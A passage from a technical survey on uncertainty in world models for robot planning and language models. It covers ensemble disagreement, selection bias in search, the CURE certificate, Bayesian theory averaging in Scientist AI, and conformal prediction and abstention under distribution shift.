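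Extra rollouts do help when the bias is small. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, measured this on a simulated version of Language-Table, where a planner picks a push to move a block to a target. They report regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best one available, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. When 5% of the training clips showed something other than the default push, going from 1 to 16 rollouts per action cut one model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed above 0.68.

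### Models that share a gap

Ensemble disagreement can reveal a world model's bias, but only when each model is wrong in its own way. Suppose five models each have errors with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 cm, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$. Then

$$\text{expected variance among the models} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{squared error of their average} = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{K},$$

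with $K = 5$. If the errors are independent, the models differ by about 5 cm and their average is off by about 2.2 cm, so the warning overstates the problem. If $\rho$ is 0.96, they differ by about 1 cm while their average is off by 4.9 cm. Adding more models barely changes this, since even infinitely many would still be off by 4.9 cm.

Errors become this correlated when all the models lack the same mechanism. If every training push took place on a dry table, none of the models has learned that a cup can skid on a film of water. They may still disagree about a wet table if it looks different from the training tables. But if the encoder that compresses the camera image has learned to discard the film because it never mattered in training, the models receive the same input for wet and dry tables. The add-on networks that Liu and colleagues use could fail this way because all five read the same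 compressed state.

Models trained on a large log can still share a gap. Suppose the operator who recorded the data pushed gently whenever a cup rattled, and the log contains no sound. Rattling cups tip more often, so more falls will follow gentle pushes even if gentleness prevents some of them. Every model trained on that log will learn that gentle pushes are risky. More data of the same kind will make the models agree more closely, and a warning for sparse data won't trigger because gentle pushes are common in the log.

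### Picking the best-looking plan

Even a world model with no bias on average will mislead a planner that searches. Suppose every available push is truly worth 0, and the model's score for each one is off by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the planner keeps only the highest, which is above 0 on average.

| Pushes compared | Average score of the winner | True value of the winner |
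| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

Among 100 scores, two or three will usually exceed 2 by luck, and the planner picks one of those. The overestimate keeps growing with the number of pushes $K$, but slowly, because on average it is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ standard deviations.

Simulating the winner again with new random numbers detects sampling luck but not errors in the world model. If the score was high because the planner had averaged too few rollouts, the new score will fall back to about 0, but if it was high because the world model is wrong about that push, the new rollouts will reproduce it.

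Search is still worthwhile when the pushes differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 pushes scores 3.5 on average and has an average true value of 1.8, which is half of what the planner expects but much better than a random push. If the model's errors are three times as large, the winner scores 7.9 and has a true value of 0.8. The tests by Kim and colleagues fit this pattern. When 5% of clips departed from the default push, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for one model and from 0.45 to 0.30 for another. When only 0.5% did, the second model's regret barely changed, going from 0.75 to 0.77.

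Errors are also rarely the same size for every push. Suppose 100 pushes are all truly worth 0, but the scores of 90 familiar ones are typically off by 0.1 and those of 10 unfamiliar ones by 1. The best familiar push will look worth about 0.25 and the best unfamiliar one about 1.5. The planner will choose an unfamiliar push more than 99% of the time, although they make up a tenth of the options. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such finds "false treasures", which exist only in the model. A later section covers the same bias in language models that plan moves in a strategy game.

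### CURE: a test of whether the data support a choice

Kim and colleagues built a procedure called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) to decide when a planner can trust its world model and what to do when it can't. It starts from an upper bound on regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_{\pi} \rVert \;+\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\bigr].$$

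Here $\pi$ is the planner, $\pi^*$ is an ideal planner that always takes the best action $a^*$ in scene $x$, and $\hat u$ is the value that the world model predicts. The number $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the model's error on the recorded data, after subtracting any error shared by all actions in a scene. (A model that overrates every push by 20 points still ranks them correctly.) The weight $\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$ is how often the planner takes an action in a scene divided by how often the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the rule that chose the recorded actions, took it. Double bars denote the root-mean-square over the recorded data.

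The proof writes regret as the sum of two differences. The first is the difference in predicted value between the ideal planner and the real one, which is the right-hand term of the bound. The second is the difference in the model's errors on their actions. It equals the average, over the recorded data, of the error multiplied by the difference in weights, so it can't exceed the root-mean-square error multiplied by the root-mean-square difference in weights. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second measures how badly the data match the choices at stake.

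If a planner always takes the action with the highest prediction, the right-hand term is zero or negative. CURE's main planner also stays close to the behaviour policy, which can make the term positive.

Nobody can compute this bound directly, because it contains the best action, which is what the planner is looking for. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with every fixed action $b$ in turn and ask how much it would gain over always doing $b$. This gives the certificate:

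$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\bigr] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert.$$

The hats mark estimates. The error $\hat\varepsilon$ comes from clips held back from training. A model passes if $\mathrm{Cert}_b$ is above $-\tau$ for every $b$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance.

In a hypothetical case, a robot can choose between two pushes, and its planner favors the one that rarely appears in the recordings. The model predicts that this push is better by 0.3, and the model's error is 0.05. Only the frequency of the rare push in the data varies.

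| Share of clips with the rare push | Support mismatch | Penalty | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.71 | −0.41 |

The predicted gain and the measured error are the same in all three rows, but the last row has too little evidence to trust the prediction. More rollouts would not change that, because they affect neither the mismatch nor the model's error.

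CURE then makes four decisions:

1. Certify. It trains three versions of the world model on the same clips. One uses ordinary training, one gives extra weight to rarely recorded actions, and one goes on to weight the actions that the planner itself picks. If none passes the certificate, CURE collects data.
2. Collect data. It looks for actions whose weight exceeds a cap $M$ and counts the missing clips. With 10,000 clips, 10 possible actions and a cap of 20, each action needs 50 clips in scenes of that kind, so one with 10 clips is short by 40. The robot carries out new actions in proportion to these shortfalls, and the models train again.
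3. Reweight. Among the versions that pass, CURE keeps the one with the largest margin, which may be the ordinary one.
4. Add rollouts. In each scene, it lists the actions whose predicted value lies within $2\hat\varepsilon$ of the best. If only one remains, the planner takes it. If the list includes a poorly recorded action, CURE goes back to collecting data. Otherwise it doubles the number of rollouts and the number of well-recorded candidates, and checks again until one action remains or the computing budget runs out.

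### What the tests of CURE found

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a ball kicked through gusts of wind, on two robot-arm tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and on Language-Table, both in simulation and with real robot video. On simulated Language-Table, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the others. On the MuJoCo task that involves contact with a block, average regret was 0.07 for decisions that passed and 0.38 for the others.

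Video quality did not identify good decisions. The 22% of Language-Table decisions with the most pixel-accurate videos had a worse regret (0.49) than the rest (0.26). Ordinary training also produced more realistic videos than CURE (22 against 80 on a measure where lower is better), but its regret was 3.1 times higher.

The certificate's answer rate, the share of decisions it let through, was only 4% when 0.5% of clips departed from the default action, 25% when 5% did, and 37% when 25% did. In the last condition, every version of the model already had almost no regret, so most of the decisions the certificate withheld would have been fine.

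The table shows regret averaged over four of the five tasks, leaving out the MuJoCo task without contact, which served as a control.

| Method | 0.5% of clips | 5% of clips | 25% of clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, no remedy | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Extra rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New clips only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Cautious score from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
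| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Where data were scarcest, most of the improvement came from new clips, and the choice of clips mattered. On simulated Language-Table, 300 new clips chosen by CURE cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number cut it only to 0.38 when they came either from the old behaviour policy or from the actions the model was most uncertain about. With so little data, spreading the clips evenly over all actions was nearly as good as using CURE, reaching 0.31. Reweighting could not help there because there was almost nothing to reweight, but at 5% it lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, or to 0.14 when the weights followed the planner.

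The guarantee assumes that the clips are independent samples from one source and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The operator who heard the rattle violates the second assumption, so CURE would certify the wrong conclusion about gentle pushes. The weights compare actions within a scene, so they don't flag a scene unlike any in the recordings, such as a wet table. On real video, nobody could carry out the actions the robot had not taken, so a separate model scored their outcomes.

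The tests also used small sets of actions. The planner chose one action from a fixed bank, with up to 128 candidates in the search tests, and kept to it for the whole video. A plan of 20 separate steps is much harder to support with recordings. Even if the recordings matched the plan's action half the time at every step, only about one recording in a million would match the whole plan, and that recording would have a weight of about a million. The method would need a new way to measure support before it could certify such plans.

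### Reasoning over many theories

CURE takes the world model as given and asks whether the data support its choices. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several co-authors propose to stop relying on a single model. In Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the basic object is a theory $\tau$, a complete account of how the data arise. A theory's posterior is its plausibility after seeing the data $D$:

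$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D).$$

The prior $P(\tau)$ is its plausibility beforehand, and $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability that it gave to the data. The simplest way to use the theories is to average their predictions, weighted by their posteriors. Here is an invented case with three theories about whether a push will break the cup:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
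| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup is free | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| Handle touches the bottle | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |
| Handle is hooked on the bottle | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 7.7%. A robot with a limit of 20% would push, even though one theory that the data haven't ruled out puts the chance at 90%. Bengio and colleagues instead use the prediction of the theory with the largest product, a theory that is cautious but still plausible. Here that prediction is 90%, so the robot would not push. They prove that with enough independent data from an unchanging source, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance this theory predicts.

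A planner's actions affect the data it collects, so they also prove a version without that condition. This version ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. It then takes the worst prediction among those kept. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the hooked-handle theory is dropped and the estimate is 10%. With $\alpha = 0.04$, it is kept and the estimate is 90%. The true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior.

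That condition greatly restricts what the system can do. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten options, each giving a random reward, in which any reward above a threshold causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, always including the true one, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, and the player rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and the player often died. At values in between, the safeguard performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

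Bengio and colleagues turned this into a design called Scientist AI in 2025. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its prior probability. They argue that ordinary training produces overconfidence because many explanations often fit the data equally well, and a model can score just as well by committing to one. Training that targets the posterior rewards the model for spreading probability across all of them.

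*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, in which a network called the Predictor learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor can average over their possible truth values. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works on the design, the Predictor gives a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

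The system can also return "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether some steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but a safeguard estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it. For questions where the Predictor may be unreliable, Bengio and colleagues also recommend using wider safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large.

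They also show that the Predictor should rarely be nearly certain when the posterior is not, for example above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The result assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will face. It concerns only how closely the Predictor matches the posterior, which may itself be wrong about the world.

### If no theory is near the truth

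Averaging over candidate theories can't help if all of them are wrong. Suppose cups tip over in 60% of pushes on a wet table, but a robot has only two theories, that they tip in 10% of pushes or in 30%. Both start out equally plausible. After 20 pushes in which 12 cups tip, the odds are about 71,000 to 1 in favour of 30%. Averaging and the cautious rule both now predict 30%, half the true rate. Since one theory has almost all the weight, the system has almost no epistemic uncertainty left to report. More data made it more confident in a wrong answer, as more rollouts did for the robot with two pushes.

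The bounds in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it, and those may underestimate harm. In the 2026 paper, they explicitly require the set of theories to include a correct one, and they say the posterior can be mistaken if the set, the prior or the data are poor.

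They reply that the set of theories can be made broad enough. In the 2026 design, theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. The Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, implies that every known scientific model can be written in this form. Long theories start with a low but nonzero prior.

This answers the worry that the set leaves out the true theory, but the true theory may still have no influence. Suppose a theory that includes the effect of water takes 30 more bits to write down than one that doesn't, so it starts out about a billion times less plausible. If every recording shows a dry table, both theories predict the recordings equally well, and adding more recordings doesn't change that ratio. The cautious rule will ignore the water theory, since even a certain disaster multiplied by a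 billionth is tiny. Making $\alpha$ small enough to keep it would also let in a huge number of far-fetched theories, including some in which every push ends badly, and the robot would hardly ever act.

Pushes on a wet table would change this quickly. If the dry theory gives a cup a 5% chance of tipping there and the water theory gives it 95%, each cup that tips shifts the odds by a factor of 19, and about seven in a row offset the factor of a billion. So the reply works if the right data arrive. The 2026 paper also requires that the data eventually reveal everything about the world that observation could reveal. A robot with only a fixed log of dry tables doesn't meet that requirement.

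Computation is a further obstacle because no system can list every program. In practice, a system weighs only the theories that its networks propose, and a theory they never propose gets no weight, whatever its prior. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements for a Predictor without building one. Reasoning with partial theories might get around this, and the 2024 paper lists it as an open problem. For example, a person might think "the table could be wet, and then the cup could skid" without a full account of friction. No single theory would then have to be right about everything, but one of the networks would still have to propose that the table could be wet.

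## When does a statistical guarantee survive the planner's own choices?

Averaging over theories requires a good theory among them, but conformal prediction does not. It treats the world model as fixed, measures the model's errors on cases held back from training, and uses those errors to build prediction sets, which are ranges of outcomes that contain the truth at a chosen rate. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. But the assumptions about the data concern where future cases come from, and a planner's own choices determine which cases it faces.

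### Ninety-nine held-out errors

Suppose a world model predicts how far a push will slide a cup. Its developers hold back 99 recorded pushes, compare each prediction with the recorded result, and sort the errors by size. For a 90% target, they take the 90th smallest error, say 1.2 cm. If the model predicts that the next push will slide the cup 10 cm, the prediction set runs from 8.8 to 11.2 cm.

If the next push comes from the same source as the 99 held-out pushes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error, so a set built from that error contains the true distance with probability 90%.

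With $n$ held-out errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the rule is to take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee as

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $X$ is the new case, $Y$ its true outcome and $C(X)$ the prediction set. (The upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal.) A 90% target needs at least 9 held-out errors and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, the rule asks for a rank that doesn't exist, and the set has to include every outcome.

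The counting argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The argument holds however bad the model is, but a very bad model makes large errors, and the sets become too wide to be useful.

Developers can make the sets narrower for easy cases by dividing each error by a warning signal such as ensemble disagreement. In the earlier example, five models' predictions had a standard deviation of 0.16 cm for a cup and 4.4 cm for a wine glass. Suppose the held-out pushes include both objects and the 90th smallest ratio of error to disagreement is 2. The cup's set is then 10 ± 0.3 cm and the wine glass's is 7 ± 8.9 cm. Unlike the raw spread, these sets contain the truth at a known rate.

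The 90% is an average over all the samples of held-out errors the developers might have drawn. If the 99 errors they drew are unusually small, the sets built from them will cover less than 90% of future cases, however many cases follow. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that this happens for about half of all calibration samples. With 99 errors, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points around 90%. With 1,000, it typically lies between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. A cautious developer with 99 errors can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, which reduces the chance of covering less than 90% to about 2.5%.

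### What the planner's choices do to coverage

Suppose a human operator made the 99 held-out pushes gently. If the planner prefers hard pushes and the model predicts them badly, the next error is more likely to rank near the top. The counting argument no longer applies, and the set may contain the truth much less than 90% of the time.

Search can make this severe. Take the earlier pushes that were all worth 0, with scores off by a standard deviation of 1. A set that extends 1.64 either side of the score contains the true value for 90% of them, but coverage for the highest-scoring push, the one the planner acts on, depends on how many it compared:

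| Pushes compared | Coverage for a random push | Coverage for the chosen push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% |

The model and the cups are the same in every row. The sets are valid for pushes picked at random, but the robot chooses its pushes by planning.

### Reweighting the held-out errors

The remedy is to count each held-out error according to how often the planner would face a case like it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked this out for situations in which the mix of cases changes but each case still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common case $x$ is in use than in the held-out data. For a new case $x$, held-out error $i$ gets the weight

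$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The developer goes through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, and stops at the error where the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The new case's error is unknown, so its weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, is assigned to an infinitely large error. If all weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose a log has 80 short pushes, all with errors below 1 cm, and 20 long ones with errors from 1.1 to 3 cm in steps of 0.1 cm. For 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest of these 100 errors, 2.1 cm, as its bound. If a planner makes long pushes 80% of the time, that bound would cover only about 64% of its pushes. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this. Long pushes are four times as common for this planner as in the log, so each gets a weight of 4, and each short push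 gets 0.25. For a new long push, the weights add up to 104, including the new push's own weight of 4. The running total, in order of increasing error, passes 90% of that at 2.9 cm, which becomes the new bound.

The wider set now rests largely on 20 pushes. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which falls from 100 to 31 here. If the log had held only two long pushes, each would have a weight of 40. A new long push would then make up 29% of the total weight, which is more than the permitted 10%, and the set would include every possible distance. A robot can take such a set as a reason to abstain. If the log held no long pushes at all, the weights would be undefined and the method could not be used.

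For a robot, a case is a state $s$ together with an action $a$, and the weight is the product of two ratios:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_t(s)}{d_b(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}.$$

The $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the planner ($t$) and the behaviour policy ($b$) take the action in that state, and the $d$ terms are how often each reaches that state. CURE uses the ratio of action probabilities as its weight to measure support. A developer can often calculate this ratio from the two policies, but the ratio of state frequencies is harder to calculate because each push changes what the robot faces next.

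### A test on real robot movements

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested the reweighting on a world model that they downloaded and left unchanged. Given two camera frames and a robot arm's movements, the model predicts the numerical features that an image-recognition network would extract from the next frame. The test data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real Franka robot arm picking, pushing and folding things. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the predicted features and those of the real next frame.

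The model's errors were larger for larger arm movements, with a correlation of 0.80. Mittal and Gupta used this to create a shift between the calibration and test cases. They ranked the 192 transitions by movement size, then drew calibration cases mostly from the small movements and test cases mostly from the large ones. At the strongest setting, the largest movement was about 20 times as common in the test cases as in the calibration cases, and the smallest was about a twentieth as common. They repeated each run 50 times, with 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws each time, and targeted 90% coverage.

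| Strength of shift | Ordinary sets | Known weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size (learned weights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, ordinary sets with a 90% target contained the truth 55% of the time. Those with an 80% target fell even further short, at 32%. The weights restored the 90% coverage by widening the average set from 0.94 to 1.28 on the error scale.

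In the "known weights" column, Mittal and Gupta used the exact ratios with which they had built the shift. A real developer would have to estimate them, which is possible without knowing any outcomes. The developer trains a classifier to tell calibration cases from cases the robot meets in use. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives a case an 80% chance of coming from use, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Errors in the weights lower the guarantee by a known amount:

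$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \mathrm{TV}(Q, \hat Q).$$

Here $Q$ is the real mix of cases in use, $\hat Q$ is the mix implied by the estimated weights, and TV (total variation) is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. This difference was below 1 percentage point for the learned weights, so the guaranteed coverage was about 89%.

This test was easy for the classifier, though, because its only input was the movement ranking that Mittal and Gupta had used to build the shift, and its formula had exactly the right form. A developer watching a real planner wouldn't know which of a scene's many features had shifted. The bound that Mittal and Gupta computed from the classifier's training loss, without needing the true weights, guaranteed only 66.5% coverage at the strongest shift.

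Capping the weights keeps a few cases from dominating, but it can lower coverage. At the strongest shift, a cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but moved the implied mix 18.7 points away from the real one, and coverage fell to 83.8%. The capped sets were calibrated for a planner that makes fewer large movements than the real one. A cap can still be worthwhile if the developer compensates for it. Pournaderi shows how to calculate the bias a cap adds, raise the coverage target to match, and choose the cap before seeing any outcomes.

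Pournaderi also shows that one very large weight need not ruin a guarantee. In his example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the cases in use, so its members have a weight of about 21. Earlier bounds depend on the largest weight, so they are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. How much the guarantee weakens depends mainly on the average weight of the most heavily weighted cases in use, counting only as large a share of cases as the permitted miss rate. With a 5% miss rate, that average is only 5.2, because the group makes up just a fifth of the cases being averaged.

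Weighting makes a single calibration less reliable, even when the weights are correct. The confidence intervals that Mittal and Gupta report imply that coverage varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points at the strongest shift, compared with 1.4 without a shift. The average of 91% therefore includes a good number of runs well below 90%, and a robot in use depends on a single run.

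The experiment also leaves out most of what makes planning hard. Mittal and Gupta designed the shift themselves, so no planner chose the movements. They drew calibration and test cases from the same 192 transitions, so the test measured the weighting and not how well the model handles new objects. Every test movement also occurred in the calibration pool, so there were no gaps in support. The physics stayed the same too, whereas the same push on a wet table leads to different outcomes, and reweighting dry pushes cannot correct for that.

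The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. A developer could score each held-out rollout by its largest error and rank whole rollouts in the same way. But the weight for a whole plan is the product of the weights for its steps, so it soon becomes as extreme as it would for CURE.

### When the calibration data help to choose the policy

So far, the planner was fixed before calibration. A developer might instead use the prediction sets to pick a planner, for example the boldest one whose sets look safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this voids the coverage guarantee because the choice depends on the calibration data. The safest-looking planner has probably benefited from lucky calibration cases, just as the best-looking push benefited from lucky scores.

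Their solution is to calibrate the choice itself. It starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose rate of harm is already acceptable and a new policy $\pi_t$ that somebody has trained to perform better. It then builds a range of policies between them:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\bigl(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr).$$

The number $\beta$ limits how much more often the robot may take an action than the safe policy would, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy pushes a cup low down 90% of the time and near the rim 10% of the time, while the new one does so 20% and 80% of the time. If low pushes tip the cup 5% of the time and rim pushes 25%, the policies in between have these rates of harm:

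| $\beta$ | Low pushes | Rim pushes | Cups tipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | 21% |

A robot doesn't know the values in the last column, so it estimates them by reweighting the safe policy's records. The search starts at the safe end and raises $\beta$ in steps, adding an allowance for the unknown next case to each estimate. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. With a limit of 16%, it would stop at a $\beta$ of about 2 or lower. Prinster and colleagues prove that the selected policy's expected harm stays within the limit plus a small term, which depends on how much $\beta$ would change if one record were different.

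Prinster and colleagues tested their control method on data selection for three prediction tasks and on a small language model that designs sequences under constraints, a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without the control, over 80% of the designed sequences soon violated the constraints. Limits above 60% on this share produced slightly better top designs than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials on impossible sequences. The exact weights take too much computation, so the tests used approximations. The guarantee also assumes that the situations the agent meets don't change over time, and it holds only on average across situations. Prinster and colleagues consider it suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy and less informative about whether one action is safe in one situation.

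### Conformal abstention for language models

A prediction set works for a distance in centimetres or a short list of outcomes, but a question in ordinary language has too many correctly worded answers to list. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the ranking to the model's uncertainty about its own answer, and uses it to decide whether the model answers or says "I don't know".

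The developer collects $n$ questions with known answers, lets the model answer them all and gives each answer an uncertainty score, such as perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words it wrote. To get an answer rate of 70% with $n = 99$, the developer takes the 70th smallest score as the threshold, and the model answers only questions that score at or below it. The counting argument guarantees an average answer rate between 70% and 71% on new questions like the old ones. The guarantee covers only how often the model answers, so it holds even if the scores are useless for predicting which answers are correct.

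A further bound concerns how often those answers are right. Let $r$ be the target answer rate, $c$ the number of calibration questions that the model got right, and $k$ the number of those that fall below the threshold. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answers}) \;\ge\; \frac{k/(c+1)}{r + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. It divides the chance that the model answers a question it gets right by the chance that it answers at all, then multiplies by the chance that it is right. Suppose the model gets 59 of the 99 questions right, and 51 of those are among the 70 it would answer. The bound is (0.85 / 0.71) × 0.596, or 71%, compared with 60% if it answered everything. If the scores had no relation to correctness, the model would answer only about 41 of the 59 questions it gets right, and the bound would be about 57%, so abstaining would gain nothing.

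Each layer of a language model contains a block, called an MLP, that researchers associate with stored facts. To get a better score, Xu and colleagues measure how much these blocks contribute to the model's internal state, how far they turn its direction, and whether the resulting state points the way it usually does when the model is right. A small additional model combines these measurements with the original model's confidence. Their idea is that an answer is more reliable when stored knowledge measurably changed the computation.

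The tests covered six question sets and three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the question sets, 75.0% of the answers given were right, more than with any of eight other scores. The gain varied a lot between question sets. For the Gemma model, a right answer got a better score than a wrong one 86% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 70% for the best alternative. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 72% and 71%. Giving the other scores the same kind of additional training often made them worse, so the training alone doesn't explain the advantage.

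The guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. This assumption fails if users start asking about another subject, or if the model works as an agent whose earlier answers determine its later questions. The guarantees also assume that the model is deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same question. Because other AI models judged which answers were correct, "correct" in the guarantees means accepted by those judges.

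The correctness bound also has a gap, because it treats accuracy on the calibration questions, $c/n$, as the model's true accuracy. With 99 questions and 59 right answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be 50%, which would lower the bound from 71% to 60%. The gap matters less with thousands of questions, but the bound is not strictly guaranteed for a small sample.

Users often care more about the error rate than the answer rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, let the user set a maximum error rate among the answers given. Their method, CIC, looks for the most permissive threshold for which the calibration data give enough confidence that the error rate stays below that maximum. Even if the model makes no mistakes, it takes 59 calibration answers to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%.

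On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a 14-billion-parameter model with an 8.8% error rate could answer 62% of questions under a 5% error limit and nearly all of them under a 10% limit. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, was wrong on 35% of CommonsenseQA questions and could answer only 13% of them under a 10% limit. Under a 5% limit, CIC found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 random splits. In the other 14, the error rate on test questions averaged 5.5%, slightly above the limit. Splits that pass such a strict test tend to do so by luck. The proof limits how often CIC returns a bad threshold, but when CIC rarely returns any, most of those it does return could still be bad. The experiments also scanned every observed score without the correction for multiple thresholds that the main proof uses.

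CIC also depends on exchangeability, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified error bounds for abstention without it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the condition by adjusting the abstention rule as feedback arrives. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the feedback, but applies to the error rate over a long run of questions, and the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

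### Average coverage and the single case

These guarantees hold on average, not for the particular cup or question at hand. A method can have good average coverage or calibration and still do badly for one group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, sets that always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10% have exactly 90% coverage. Reweighting doesn't solve this, since it only changes the mix of cases being averaged.

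Ideally, the sets would have 90% coverage for every possible input, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this is impossible to guarantee in general. A robot's camera sees each exact scene only once, so there are no past errors from that scene to rank. Errors from other scenes can't provide the guarantee without assumptions about how similar scenes behave.

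A developer can do better for groups named in advance by calibrating each one separately. For example, half-hidden cups would get their own list of at least nine errors for a 90% target. Checking coverage separately for narrow and wide sets also helps, since it may reveal that the narrow ones are too confident. But neither step helps with a group nobody thought of, such as cups on wet tables.

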